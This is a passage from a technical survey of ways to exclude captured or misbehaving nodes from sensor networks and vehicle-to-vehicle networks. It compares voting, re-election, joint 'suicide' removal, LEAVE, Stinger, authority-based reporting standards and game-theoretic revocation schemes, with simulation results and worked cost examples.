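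Moore and colleagues compare three ways of removing a captured node from the network. Its neighbours can vote it out, they can stop re-electing it, or one neighbour can remove it by leaving too. The comparison assumes that captured nodes make up much less than a third of the network but share their keys, lie and act together.

### Voting out

In the voting scheme that Moore and colleagues use as a baseline, the owner creates a removal secret for each node before deployment, splits it into shares, and gives them to the nodes that may vote on that node. A set number of shares is enough to reconstruct the secret, and fewer reveal nothing about it. To vote against B, a node broadcasts its share of B's secret. Once enough shares are public, any voter can reconstruct the secret and send proof of it through the network, and the other nodes then delete the keys they have in common with B.

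The proof relies on a hash function, which turns a value into a short code that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Nodes store the removal secret hashed twice, and the removal order contains it hashed once. To check an order, a node hashes the code in it again and compares the result with its stored code. Nobody can forge the order from the stored code, because that would require reversing the hash.

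A broadcast share stays public, so a voter can't take back a mistaken vote. Suppose that five votes remove a node, and that each of its 20 voters wrongly votes against it once a year on average. The mistaken votes would accumulate and remove an honest node after about three and a half months. The scheme therefore divides time into sessions with separate secrets, and votes count only within their session. With weekly sessions, the chance that five voters make this mistake in any given week is about 1 in 33,000. But every session needs its own stored shares, and true accusations also expire if too few witnesses vote before the session ends.

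Voting also delays isolation, because several neighbours must first catch the offender. Clulow and Moore point out in *Suicide for the Common Good* that an attacker can avoid removal by misbehaving in front of too few nodes to reach the threshold. If removal takes five votes, for example, a bad node can cheat the same four neighbours indefinitely.

Captured nodes can also gather in one place and vote out every other node there. If five votes are enough to remove a node, five captured nodes can remove all the honest nodes in a neighbourhood of 60. If they can vote wherever they go, they can then repeat this in other neighbourhoods. Existing schemes prevented this by letting only a node's original neighbours vote on it, which works only if nodes stay where they are.

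Open membership makes the problem worse, as *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026) found in experiments with robots that vote each other out. A swarm of 12 robots admitted newcomers, each with a 50% chance of being faulty or malicious. When newcomers gained voting power early, bad robots were more likely to band together to vote out honest ones. When newcomers gained it later, the swarm made fewer mistakes and almost doubled in size.

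### Re-election

Moore and colleagues instead make nodes collect votes in their favour. Each node needs a new access token for every period, and its voters hold the shares of that token. The node requests their shares, reconstructs the token and broadcasts it. A neighbour that no longer trusts the node deletes its shares of the node's future tokens. This is permanent, since an attacker who later captures the neighbour cannot recover the deleted shares. To punish the node temporarily, the neighbour can delete only the shares for the next few periods.

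The tokens come from a hash chain. The owner hashes a random value repeatedly, and the node uses the results in reverse order. A neighbour that has the last result can check the token for week three by hashing it three times. The neighbour can't calculate the token for week four, because that would mean reversing the hash.

Re-election can require the same number of voters to remove a node as voting out does. If a node has 20 voters and needs 16 approvals, five voters can remove it by withholding approval. Unlike in voting out, a voter that sends nothing counts against the node, so an honest node can lose its place because some neighbours have flat batteries or have moved out of range.

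A lower requirement protects honest nodes but also helps colluders. If five approvals are enough, 16 of the 20 voters would have to withhold theirs to remove an honest node. But six captured nodes that can vote on one another could keep each other in the network indefinitely, even if every honest neighbour had deleted its shares. A bad node without colluding nodes to approve it still keeps its access until the current period ends.

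In a lighter version, each node periodically broadcasts a "buddy list" of the neighbours it trusts. Nodes with neighbours in common compare their lists, and each decides how much support a neighbour needs. A cautious node might drop a neighbour as soon as one other node's list omits it, while a relaxed node might keep dealing with any neighbour that two others still support. Moore and colleagues suggest that a mixture of the two could work well in normal times and still cope with a serious attack, but they did not simulate this.

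Each node authenticates its list with a key that it reveals only in the next period. Other nodes can then use the key to check the list, but by then it is too late to forge one.

Moore (2008), in *Cooperative attack and defense in distributed networks*, observes that buddy lists implicitly create a reputation system. Like CORE, they contain only positive reports. But if cautious nodes cut off a neighbour when its name is missing from a single list, the omission works like an accusation, and one liar can make every cautious node in range cut off an honest neighbour.

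In *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (2026), drones build maps together, and each drone vouches for another identity only after it has itself checked at least 2,000 cells of that identity's map data and found at most 1% of them wrong. A drone revokes an identity at an error rate of 2%. Before a drone trusts an identity, it still visits areas that only that identity has reported, but gives them lower priority.

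### Joint removal

Clulow and Moore propose letting a single witness remove a misbehaving node by giving up its own membership too, which they call suicide. When node A catches node M misbehaving, A broadcasts a signed note that names them both. The other nodes check the signature and then isolate both A and M. Even a small device can manage this signature, because it is the device's last computation for the network.

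The accusation is credible because the accuser must leave the network too, and a captured node is useful to an attacker only while it remains inside. An attacker loses one captured node for each honest node it removes by false accusation. If 20 of 1,000 nodes are captured and all 20 make false accusations, 960 honest nodes remain and the attacker has none left. The result is the same if honest nodes accuse all 20 first. Under voting with a threshold of five, the same 20 nodes could remove every honest node that they were entitled to vote on.

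Joint removal is fast because it needs only one witness, but a correct accusation also removes the honest node that made it, so there is at least one false exclusion for each bad node removed. This still helps the network while honest nodes are a large majority, because losing equal numbers of both reduces the share of captured nodes.

This reasoning treats all nodes as equally valuable, but an attacker can sacrifice a captured node at the edge of the network to remove the only node connecting two parts of it. A cheap sensor should also never be able to remove a base station. Clulow and Moore suggest that removing a more valuable node could require two sacrifices, and that the owner could send reinforcements to areas with many removals.

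Accusers must also care more about the network than about staying in it. This is reasonable when one owner deploys all the nodes, but not in a file-sharing network, where each peer has its own interests. *Digital suicide proposed as network defence* (Dunn, 2007) reported Moore's view that using the idea for ordinary PCs would require a single company to own or control the network. Joint removal therefore fits poorly with fully open systems unless accusers get something in return. *Revocation Games in Ephemeral Networks*, by Raya, Manshaei and colleagues, later used game theory to analyse accusers' choices. Moore also adapted the method into a milder form for cars.

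*A study on certificate revocation in mobile ad hoc networks* describes a related scheme in which fewer and fewer nodes can make accusations, until the network can no longer remove bad nodes promptly. The paper proposes restoring some nodes' ability to accuse.

### When the accuser might be wrong

Joint removal works much worse when detection is uncertain. If 70% of accusations are right, each one removes an average of 0.7 bad nodes and 1.3 honest ones, including the accuser. Just 25 of the false reports that Marti and colleagues' watchdogs made in a typical run could have removed all 50 honest nodes, if no node had appeared in more than one report.

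Moore and colleagues suggest that a node could estimate the probability that each suspicious incident was malicious and accuse the suspect once these probabilities add up to 1. Two incidents at 0.7 each would be enough. So would ten at 0.1, although there is a 35% chance that all ten were innocent if they are independent. A total that never falls also has the same problem as stale votes. Alternatively, several witnesses could share their estimates and use a weighted lottery to choose which of them makes the accusation.

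A later proposal reduces the price instead. Chen, Patankar and colleagues, in *Zigzag*, give each node a trust score between 0 and 1, and an accusation lowers both nodes' scores by the same amount:

loss = β × (accuser's trust) × (accused's trust)

The accuser chooses β, between 0 and 1, according to how serious the attack appears. If β is 0.5 and the two nodes' scores are 0.8 and 0.5, each node loses 0.2. A trusted authority later reviews the accusation. If it finds the accusation justified, the accuser gets its 0.2 back with a bonus, and the accused gets nothing back. If it finds the accusation false, only the accused gets its 0.2 back.

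When β is 1 and both nodes are fully trusted, both scores fall to zero, as in the original method. But a node with a trust score of 0.1 can never lower another node's score by more than 0.1, so an attacker can't use a distrusted node to reduce a trusted node's score to zero. The milder penalty also leaves a real offender partly active until the review, and the method depends on an authority that usually judges correctly.

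### Provoking several accusers at once

An attacker could make a captured node misbehave in front of many neighbours, so that several honest nodes sacrifice themselves at once to remove it. Moore and colleagues call this a flypaper attack. A base station can prevent it by accepting only one accusation against the captured node. Without a base station, each witness waits a random time before accusing, and doesn't accuse if it hears another accusation first.

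A longer maximum wait reduces duplicate accusations but slows isolation. Suppose 60 nodes witness an offence, each waits up to ten seconds, and an accusation takes a tenth of a second to reach the others. On average, the first accusation comes after about 0.16 seconds, and about 0.6 duplicates follow before the other witnesses hear it. A maximum wait of 60 seconds would reduce the duplicates to about 0.1. The first of 60 witnesses would still act after about one second, but a lone witness would wait 30 seconds on average.

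Timestamps resolve the remaining duplicates. Nodes wait until all the accusations have had time to spread, then honour only the one with the earliest timestamp, so the other accusers keep their membership. This requires roughly synchronised clocks. Nodes could compare random numbers instead, but timestamps are more efficient because earlier accusations have usually spread further.

In a trolling attack, a node appears in several places at once, for example by using copies of itself or a powerful transmitter. The earliest-timestamp rule also handles this attack if all the copies use the same identity and the network is connected. But if an attacker splits the network, each part can lose one honest node because of a single captured node. Once the parts reconnect, nodes could readmit every accuser except the first if they had kept the accusations and blacklisted nodes instead of deleting their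 keys.

These attacks can still waste battery power, so Moore and colleagues simulated 1,000 nodes with an average of 60 neighbours each. Nodes passed on an accusation only if it was the first they had received or had an earlier timestamp than any they had received before. A single accusation made every node broadcast once and check one signature. Two simultaneous accusations increased this workload by about 50%.

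One would expect this if half the nodes receive the later-stamped accusation first and then have to process both. By the same reasoning, a third accusation would add about 33% of the original workload and a fourth 25%, and ten accusations would bring the total to about 2.9 times the original. In the simulation, most further accusations also added less work than the previous one, and the total stayed within a small multiple of the original. The simulation measured only workload, so it does not show how quickly or accurately joint removal isolates bad nodes.

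### What each rule costs

The table applies Moore and colleagues' cost formulas to an invented network of 1,000 nodes, with 20 voters per node and weekly sessions for a year. Five votes remove a node under the voting scheme, and five approvals keep it in under re-election.

| Rule | Routine messages per node each week | Messages to remove one node | Voting data stored per node |
|---|---|---|---|
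| Voting out | none | 5 local votes and a network-wide order | over 6,000 values |
| Re-election with tokens | 5 single messages and 2 local broadcasts | none | about 2,100 values |
| Buddy lists | 1 local broadcast | none | none in advance |
| Joint removal with signatures | none | 1 network-wide broadcast | none |

Moore and colleagues conclude that voting out is more efficient when misbehaviour is rare, and re-election when there are many attackers. In this example, re-election with tokens takes 364,000 transmissions a year. A network-wide removal order takes about 1,000, because every node passes it on. Even if 60 neighbours relay each of the five votes, a removal takes only about 1,300 transmissions, so the network would have to remove about 280 nodes a year before re-election took fewer transmissions.

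Attackers can change this balance by repeatedly casting too few votes to remove a node, which adds message traffic. Joint removal avoids these wasted votes and takes about 1,000 transmissions per accusation, but the network also loses the accuser.

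## Cars that must exclude a false sender within seconds

Joint removal needs only one accuser and one message, which makes it attractive where a bad device can do harm within seconds, as among cars that warn each other by radio. A car can broadcast that it is braking hard or that there is an accident ahead, and the cars behind may react before their drivers can see the danger. A selfish driver could report a fake accident to clear the road, and a malicious one could send false braking messages to cause a crash. A broken sensor could do the same damage.

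In 2007 and 2008, researchers proposed two ways for cars to exclude a false sender on their own. Under LEAVE, cars pool their accusations against it. Under Stinger, one car can silence a neighbour but must silence itself too. Both use accusations and keep no score of good conduct.

### Why a central authority acts too late

Networks of cars are less open than file-sharing networks because a certification authority, such as a national vehicle registry, gives each car a certificate and keys for signing its messages. Cars ignore messages without a valid signature. This keeps out unregistered devices but does not stop a registered car from sending false messages. The authority can revoke such a car's certificate by adding the certificate to a list and sending the list to all the other cars.

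Raya, Papadimitratos and colleagues (2007) explain why this takes too long in *Eviction of Misbehaving and Faulty Nodes in Vehicular Networks*. The authority first needs enough evidence to decide that a car is faulty or malicious, and then has to get the new list to cars that may be far from any roadside station. Two cars with a radio range of 300 metres, each driving towards the other at 100 km/h, are in contact for only about 11 seconds. Cars send safety messages about every 0.3 seconds, so a bad car can send more than 30 false ones to each oncoming car in that time.

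The list of revoked certificates also grows with the network. To shorten it, Raya and colleagues propose a Bloom filter, a compact record that flags every revoked certificate but also a few valid ones. A larger filter flags fewer valid certificates but takes longer to send.

Reputation also works poorly when contacts are short. Raya and colleagues chose to add up accusations partly because reputation systems need long observation periods, and two cars that pass on a motorway may never meet again.

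### LEAVE: pooling accusations

Under LEAVE, each car checks the messages it receives against its own sensors and against what other cars report. For example, a car driving at full speed through the site of a reported traffic jam can tell that the report is false. The car then broadcasts a signed warning that names the sender.

Cars that receive such warnings calculate an eviction quotient for the suspect:

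Q = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / P

where P is the number of the suspect's neighbours that the calculating car has encountered, n is the number of them that have accused the suspect, and each w is the weight of one accusation. An accuser that nobody has accused has a weight of 1. Otherwise, its weight is 1 minus the share of its own neighbours that have accused it. Only cars within radio range of both the suspect and the calculating car count as neighbours, because they can hear the suspect and also report what they heard.

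If Q exceeds 0.5, the car ignores the suspect and tells others to do the same in a "disregard" message signed by several accusers. In simulations, requiring more than four signatures made little difference to how many cars LEAVE warned in advance.

Suppose a suspect has 20 neighbours and 12 of them accuse it. If nobody has accused those 12, Q is 12/20, or 0.6, and the suspect is excluded. If a quarter of each accuser's neighbours have accused that accuser, each accusation has a weight of 0.75, so Q is 0.45 and the suspect stays.

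This discount is the part of LEAVE closest to reputation, since a car's record affects how much others believe it. But the record contains only accusations, so a car can't earn extra credibility through good conduct.

Raya and colleagues calculate how many attackers it takes to evict an honest car. If a share x of the neighbourhood accuses every honest car and the honest cars do not respond, Q equals x, so the attackers need a majority. If the honest cars accuse all the attackers, the attackers' votes lose weight and Q falls to x², so the attackers need about 71% of the neighbourhood.

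The discount also weakens honest accusations. When both sides accuse each other, the same formula gives an attacker a quotient of (1 − x)², which drops below 0.5 once attackers make up more than 29% of the neighbourhood. Between 29% and 71%, neither side can evict the other, so an honest majority protects honest cars but cannot always remove attackers.

An eviction under LEAVE lasts only while the cars remain in contact, and only the authority can revoke a certificate. A group of liars can therefore make nearby cars temporarily ignore an honest car, but cannot expel it from the network.

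### Stinger: silencing a neighbour and oneself

*Fast exclusion of errant devices from vehicular networks* (Moore, Raya and colleagues, 2008) adapted joint removal to cars. A car that detects a bad neighbour broadcasts a signed "sting" naming itself and the neighbour, and every car that receives the sting ignores messages from both. Unlike joint removal, a sting is temporary. Both cars can still receive safety messages and relay those from other cars, so the accuser's driver loses little.

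A sting also stays local, because cars travel in separate groups and no message could reach a whole country in time. If the bad car drives on, it meets cars that have not heard about it, and one of them must sting it again. One bad car can therefore cause several honest ones to be ignored in different places. To limit the damage, each car ignores only the first accuser of any given offender, so it never loses contact with two honest cars because of the same bad one.

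Cars may issue more than one sting, because otherwise an attacker could drive along a motorway, openly misbehaving, and use up the stings of every car it passed. But cars that heard an accuser's first sting ignore its later ones, so a second sting works only among new neighbours.

### How long cars stayed exposed

Moore and colleagues simulated 150 cars with a radio range of 300 metres, travelling at an average of 60 km/h in a city area of 2.4 by 2.4 kilometres, in 200-second runs. They measured exposure, the average time an honest car spent within range of a bad car it was not yet ignoring. Time to isolation would be harder to define here, because each car keeps its own blacklist and the bad car is never excluded everywhere at once.

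Without either method, honest cars were exposed to a single bad car for an average of 29.8 seconds. The table shows how much each method reduced this time, depending on how close a car had to be to detect misbehaviour. The Stinger figures are for stings that receivers did not rebroadcast.

| Detection range | Exposure with LEAVE | Exposure with Stinger |
|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 2.9 s | 0.6 s |
| 200 m | 11.4 s | 4.1 s |
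| 100 m | 25.8 s | 8.6 s |

The paper's text also gives 25.3 seconds for LEAVE at 100 metres. With either figure, LEAVE cut exposure at that range by about 15% at most, whereas Stinger cut it by 71%.

The voting rule probably explains much of the difference. With cars spread evenly, only 11% of those within 300 metres of the offender are also within 100 metres. LEAVE needs accusations from half the neighbourhood, while Stinger needs only one, so LEAVE has to wait until more cars have passed close to the offender.

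A short detection range is also realistic for some attacks. If a sender invents a crash, cars next to the reported location can see that the road is clear, while cars further back believe the warning and brake.

Raya and colleagues had reported better results for LEAVE a year earlier. In city and mixed traffic, once there were enough cars on the road, 80% to 90% of them knew about the attacker before they received its first message. At high densities, the others needed less than two seconds to start ignoring it. However, those simulations assumed that cars detected the attacker perfectly and from anywhere within radio range, which is LEAVE's best case in the table.

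### Mistaken and malicious accusations

Stinger is fast, but it also leads honest cars to ignore some good neighbours. When detection was error-free and there was one bad car, honest cars ignored only 0.3% of their good neighbours, all of them accusers. With a 5% chance of a false accusation per minute of interaction, they ignored 12%. Rebroadcasting stings shortened exposure to bad cars but spread false accusations further, so the share of good neighbours ignored rose to 18% with one rebroadcast and 20% with two.

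Stings never expired in the simulations, but real ones would. The number of good neighbours a car would ignore in practice therefore depends on how long a sting lasts, which the simulations did not vary.

LEAVE tolerated false-positive rates of up to 10% per minute, because a few mistaken cars can't outvote their neighbours. Moore and colleagues add that this holds only if the mistakes are independent. Cars that run the same software may well make the same mistake. For example, cars commonly check whether another car's reported position lies on a road. If a new road is missing from the map, every car on it could accuse every other, and a vote would not protect them.

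Missed detections mattered much less. Raising the chance of missing a bad car to 10% per minute had almost no effect on either method.

Moore and colleagues then let attackers control up to 15 of the 150 cars, with a detection range of 200 metres and no detection errors. When all 15 sent false safety messages but did not misuse stings, honest cars using Stinger without rebroadcasts ignored 2.8% of their good neighbours. When the attackers also stung every honest car in range, the share rose to 21.2%.

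It did not rise further because once a car has accepted a sting from an attacker, it ignores that attacker, so each attacker can make it ignore only one honest neighbour this way. The false stings even reduced exposure, since they led honest cars to ignore the attackers sooner. An attacker that wants others to believe its false warnings therefore does better not to sting anyone.

Rebroadcasting stings made this abuse much more work to handle, because cars must check the signature on every message. With 15 attackers, each car received 65 messages without rebroadcasts, 311 with one rebroadcast and 588 with two. Moore and colleagues therefore recommend Stinger without rebroadcasts.

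False votes had no effect on LEAVE when the attackers voted independently. Moore and colleagues argue that a coordinated group with enough votes could evict every honest car it met. They did not simulate this because they considered the outcome obvious, so the evidence that LEAVE resists abuse covers only attackers who do not coordinate.

The number of attackers needed to evict a car depends on how cars treat disregard messages. If four signatures are always enough, slightly more than four attackers could evict anyone, even in heavy traffic. Raya and colleagues recommend that a car collect several disregard messages and check that their signatures come from a majority of the neighbourhood. A group of five attackers would then succeed only where there were few other cars, such as on a country road at night.

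### Dense traffic and a combined rule

In simulations with ten bad cars, denser traffic increased exposure under LEAVE and slightly reduced it under Stinger. Denser traffic also increased the number of messages under LEAVE, because every neighbour that detects an offender sends a warning. Under Stinger, one sting is usually enough, so the number of messages stayed about the same. Varying the average speed between 50 and 80 km/h made no clear difference to either method.

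Moore and colleagues found the longer exposure under LEAVE surprising. One possible reason is that LEAVE's threshold is a share of the neighbourhood, so excluding a car takes six full-weight accusations with ten neighbours and 21 with 40. More cars also mean more witnesses, which would cancel out the higher threshold if they could all detect the offender immediately. They could in the earlier simulations, and denser city traffic helped LEAVE there.

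Since neither method was better in every respect, Moore and colleagues proposed combining them. A car uses LEAVE as long as the expected exposure is acceptable for the type of warning. A warning about a distant accident, for instance, allows more time than one about sudden braking. When LEAVE would take too long, the car switches to Stinger, but voting continues. If the votes later confirm that the accused car is bad, the other cars start listening to the accuser again.

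Cars do not have to agree on which method to use, because every car acts on both stings and disregard messages. Under the combined rule, honest cars would lose less by making accusations, and false accusers would still be silenced unless they had enough accomplices to win the vote.

Moore and colleagues left testing to future work. One difficulty they mention is that a car would have to estimate, from its own surroundings, how long LEAVE would take. The vote could also release accusers too late to help much. With a detection range of 100 metres, LEAVE took so long that an accuser might be out of range of its old neighbours before the vote cleared it.

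### Reporting to an authority today

Current standards cover how cars report misbehaviour to an authority, but not what cars should do before the authority acts. In January 2026, the European standards organisation ETSI updated its specification for these reports, *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Security; Misbehaviour Reporting service; Release 2* (2026). When a car detects misbehaviour, it signs and encrypts a report and sends it to a misbehaviour authority. The authority decides whether to act, for example by having the misbehaving sender's certificate revoked.

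Each report must include the suspicious messages and the sender's certificate, so the authority can check who sent them. The authority can also tell from the messages alone that something is false if one gives an impossible speed or two from the same car contradict each other. If a message conflicts only with the reporting car's radar, the report can include the radar reading, but the authority then has to trust that reading.

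ETSI describes misbehaviour reporting as "not a real time process". A car can send its reports over a mobile network, but it may also store them until it reaches the owner's home Wi-Fi, a charging station or a garage. It does not wait for a decision on them. The specification does not cover the car's own immediate reaction to the misbehaving car, and it mentions voting and reputation only as examples of ways to detect misbehaviour.

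In the United States, the engineering association SAE International published its own format for such reports, *V2X Misbehavior Reporting* (August 2024). An industry white paper, 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024), notes the lack of standards for deciding what should happen to a car after a report, and calls for fair and proportionate remedies. For instance, a car with a faulty sensor might need only a software update, while a persistent attacker might lose its certificates.

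Revocation is still too slow to close the gap that LEAVE and Stinger were meant to fill. According to *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026), a car can meet a compromised car and leave its radio range before news of the revocation arrives. The paper suggests certificates that expire sooner, or blocklists that roadside units send in real time.

Another approach is to make the bad car revoke itself. Raya and colleagues proposed in 2007 that the authority order a tamper-resistant chip in the car to erase its keys, but an attacker could block the order. *REWIRE* (Förster, Löhr and colleagues, 2015) extended the idea to cars that use pseudonyms. The authority broadcasts a request that only the chip holding the relevant pseudonym acts on, so the authority can exclude the car without learning whose it is. Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues (2024) describe their version as the first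 to guarantee a maximum revocation time even when strong attackers interfere with the network. That maximum doesn't include the time the authority needs to collect evidence and reach a decision.

Pseudonyms also complicate local exclusion, because cars change them frequently to keep their journeys from being tracked. A car that has just received a sting can change its pseudonym and look like a different car to its neighbours. This amounts to whitewashing without leaving the network. If a car could use several pseudonyms at once, it could also cast several votes under LEAVE. Authorities can prevent this by issuing pseudonyms that are valid only one at a time.

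### Scores and votes held by an authority

In some recent designs, cars report to the authority continuously so that it can act faster. *CATS* (Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 2025) combines a reputation score with accusations for cars that share sensor data, for instance to show each other what is behind a parked van. Each car compares the data it receives with what its own sensors detect and sends the authority a vote for or against the sender.

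If a car's score falls below a threshold, the authority quickly marks the car as untrusted. Other cars then stop using its data but keep checking it, so the car can recover. The threshold in the experiments was 0.998 on a normalised scale. Because a car can lose so little reputation before it is marked, the score works much like an accusation rule. A ban requires votes against the car in two separate 20-second windows, so a single misunderstanding is less likely to lead to exclusion.

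Asavisanu and colleagues simulated rush-hour traffic in Berlin and Boston, with more than 27,000 cars on the road at any moment. On average, the authority banned misbehaving cars in less than 58 seconds. The untrusted state reduced the harm these cars did before the ban. In Boston, with 5% of cars misbehaving, it cut the share of bad messages that got through from 0.60% to 0.05%, while the share of good messages that cars wrongly rejected stayed at about 0.68%.

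The penalty for accusing another car is milder than under Stinger. After voting against one car, a car can't vote against any other for a set period, but other cars still accept its messages. Two hostile cars can therefore get an honest one banned temporarily, but they then have to wait longer than the ban lasts before they can do it again.

A method that relies on scores alone takes longer to exclude a false sender. In *IPEK* (Abasıkeleş-Turgut, 2026), the authority updates each car's trust score every 50 seconds and revokes a car after three consecutive scores below a threshold. Revocation therefore takes at least 100 seconds from the first low score. The delay protects honest cars from being revoked over a brief burst of bad reports.

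IPEK targets attackers that build up trust by reporting potholes truthfully and then lie about an accident near a school. It lowers a car's trust score more for a lie about a serious event. One such lie lowers a score of 0.8 to about 0.27, and the car then needs 43 correct reports about trivial events to recover.

Abasıkeleş-Turgut tested IPEK with 150 simulated cars in a 2 by 2 kilometre area, about the same scale as the 2008 experiments. With up to 25% attackers, its false-positive rate ranged from 0.9% to 15.5% depending on the attack, compared with 7.8% to 49.7% for the beta reputation system. But the beta system detected attackers sooner. Both failed when more than about a third of the cars colluded and lied about each other. In the simulation, every message arrived and the authority was always within reach, so delays on real roads would probably be longer.

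### Platoons: moving the suspect to the back

A platoon is a line of vehicles that drive very close together, each using data from those ahead to adjust its speed. A vehicle in a platoon cannot simply ignore a false sender in front of it, because it needs accurate data to keep its distance. If every vehicle fell back to a safe distance, the platoon would lose its fuel savings, and one false accusation could break it up.

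In *PRIME*, Kalogiannis, Hartmann and Papadimitratos adapt the idea behind Stinger to this case. A vehicle that detects false data reports the sender to the platoon leader, who orders the accused vehicle to pull out. The vehicle in front of the accused checks with its rear sensor that the accused has left. The accuser must then pull out too and rejoin at the back. Only after that may the accused rejoin, behind the accuser, where no vehicle depends on its data.

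In simulations of seven-vehicle platoons, some false data caused collisions when the gaps were five metres and nobody reacted. PRIME prevented these collisions if it started within 750 milliseconds of the attack. If it started later, it only made them less severe. This leaves little time to collect votes, which favours a rule that needs only one accuser. The accuser rejoined the platoon in under 40 seconds, a much smaller sacrifice than permanent removal.

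An accuser always ends up second to last, which still discourages false reports because a vehicle can't move forward by accusing the one ahead. The exception is at the back of the platoon, where the last two vehicles can cause disruption by repeatedly accusing each other and swapping places. Kalogiannis and colleagues suggest that the leader keep a history of accusations and refuse requests from unreliable accusers. Like LEAVE's discount, this would add a small element of reputation to a system of accusations.

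PRIME also depends on the accused vehicle and the leader following the rules. A vehicle that refuses to pull out stays in place for the time being, though its refusal gives others a stronger reason to report it to the authorities. A dishonest leader can ignore reports. An accused vehicle could change its pseudonym after pulling out and ask to rejoin as a stranger somewhere other than the back. To prevent this, Kalogiannis and colleagues suggest recognising the vehicle physically, for example with another vehicle's laser scanner.

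## When a self-interested agent will make an accusation

LEAVE and Stinger both depend on cars accusing the offenders they detect. But the accuser bears the burden of accusing, while every car nearby benefits once the offender is gone, so each car would rather leave the accusation to another. In *Revocation Games in Ephemeral Networks* (2008), Raya and colleagues worked out when a self-interested car would still accuse. Some of the same researchers later added rewards for accusers and a record of each device's past conduct.

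### Accusations for brief contacts

Raya and colleagues study "ephemeral networks", where contacts are short and neighbours keep changing. They repeat their argument for LEAVE that such contacts often end before a car has built a useful record of its neighbour. They add that traditional reputation systems are designed around one kind of misbehaviour, such as dropping packets, whereas a car can lie about ice, accidents or its own position.

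An attacker with a bad reputation can recover by behaving well until its neighbours forget its past misbehaviour, whereas revocation shuts it out until it obtains new credentials. The difference is smaller for temporary local exclusions, like those under LEAVE and Stinger.

The argument based on brief contacts applies to reputations that each node builds from its own observations, but a record that travels with the car would be available as soon as contact begins.

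### Three cars and two votes

Only cars that have detected the attacker take part in the game. They act in turn, in the order in which they get access to the radio channel, and each car knows what the earlier ones did. A car has three options:

- It can abstain, which costs nothing in itself.
- It can vote against the attacker, at a cost of v.
- It can remove the attacker alone by sacrificing its own current identity, as in joint removal, at a cost of 1.

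Costs are measured in pseudonyms, because the authority gives each car only a limited number. A vote costs less than one pseudonym, for example because it uses up part of a quota. If the attacker stays, every car suffers harm c.

Suppose three cars have detected an attacker, two votes remove it, v is 0.1 and c is 0.5. We can solve such a game by working backwards from the last move.

If one earlier car has voted, the third car votes too and removes the attacker, because it loses only 0.1 by voting but would lose 0.5 if the attacker stayed. If neither has voted, it abstains, because its vote would achieve nothing and it would lose 1 by making a sacrifice.

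The second car can predict this, so if the first car has voted, the second abstains and leaves the third to vote. If the first has abstained, the second has to vote, because otherwise the third will abstain too.

The first car therefore abstains and loses nothing, while the other two lose 0.1 each. It can free-ride only because it moves first. The table shows how the result changes with the harm.

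| Harm to each car if the attacker stays | First car | Second car | Third car | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | abstains | abstains | abstains | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | abstains | votes | votes | 0.2 |
| 2 | abstains | abstains | sacrifices itself | 1 |

When the harm is 0.09, the group would lose less from two votes than from the attacker, but no single car gains by voting. When the harm is 2, the third car would rather sacrifice itself than suffer the harm, so the other two let it. The group then loses five times what it would have lost from two votes.

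The same reasoning works for any number of cars. If c is less than v, every car abstains. If c is between v and 1, a car abstains as long as the cars after it can cast all the votes still needed, and votes if they would be one short. If c is greater than 1, every car abstains except the last, which sacrifices itself.

When Raya and colleagues simulated the version that leaves the work to the last cars, no cars were removed, because those due to act last had driven out of range before their turn.

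### When the harm grows with time

A more realistic assumption is that the harm increases by δ each turn the attacker remains, without limit if nobody removes it. Suppose δ is 0.3 and the other numbers stay the same.

If the first car votes, the second can complete the removal at once, for a total cost of 0.4 including the harm so far. If the second left it to the third car, its cost would be 0.6, so it votes. If the first car abstains, the second does too, because the third will then have to sacrifice itself. The first car would then suffer two turns of harm, for a cost of 0.6. Its cost from voting is only 0.4, so it votes, and now the third car free-rides.

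In general, a car votes if enough cars remain to complete the vote and

v + (r − 1)δ < 1

where r is the number of votes still needed. The left side is the cost of voting and waiting for the other votes, and the right side is the cost of a sacrifice. If voting would take too long or too few voters remain, a car waits for a later one to sacrifice itself, provided that some cars are still to come but fewer than 1/δ. Otherwise it sacrifices itself. In the example, the first car would switch from voting to sacrificing itself once δ exceeded 0.9.

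Raya and colleagues also calculate how many votes a removal should require. A higher number n gives the attacker more time, but M colluding attackers can then remove fewer honest cars, at most M/n if each votes once. The total cost is

C = n + M/n

which is lowest when n is the square root of M, or the number of detectors if that is smaller. With 16 attackers, four votes give a cost of 8, compared with 17 for one vote and 10 for eight.

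This formula gives losing an honest car no more weight than one more turn of harm. If losing an honest car counted four times as much, the best number of votes would double. The best number would also be higher if attackers could vote repeatedly.

### RevoGame against voting and sacrifice

The RevoGame protocol is based on the version with growing harm. Before each move, a car estimates the harm, the number of attackers and the number of detectors still taking part, then applies the rules above.

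Raya and colleagues simulated 303 cars in Manhattan with a radio range of about 150 metres. Attackers made up 5% to 30% of the cars, and all colluded to remove honest ones. Each attacker's message caused a harm of 0.1, casting a vote lowered a car's payoff by 0.02, and honest cars recognised a false message 80% of the time. The alternatives were a fixed requirement of five votes and a rule under which any car that detected an attacker sacrificed itself.

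RevoGame removed slightly more attackers than sacrifice did, and far fewer honest cars. Fixed voting was the slowest method. It protected honest cars best when there were few attackers, but its costs rose faster than RevoGame's as the number of attackers grew, partly because too few detectors remained to reach five votes.

Much of RevoGame's advantage probably came from its low threshold, which was usually one vote. The comparison was therefore largely between one accusation with a small loss to the accuser, five such accusations, and one accusation with a large loss. A fixed rule of one vote might have done about as well, but the researchers did not test it.

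A single vote is also enough to remove an honest car by mistake. The simulations used an error rate of one misjudged message per 10,000 honest ones, after initial runs showed that a rate of 1% could remove many honest cars. With a message every 0.3 seconds, a 1% error rate would give each detector an 87% chance of wrongly accusing a given neighbour within a minute, compared with 2% at the lower rate.

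The removals were also very local. On average, only about 4% to 7% of honest cars ignored any given attacker, whichever method they used.

### OREN: rewards and a record that travels

*OREN* (Bilogrevic, Manshaei and colleagues, 2011) objects that RevoGame's parameters are difficult to estimate repeatedly, and that checking other devices' signatures before each move may take longer than the devices stay in contact. Under OREN, devices therefore choose their actions simultaneously.

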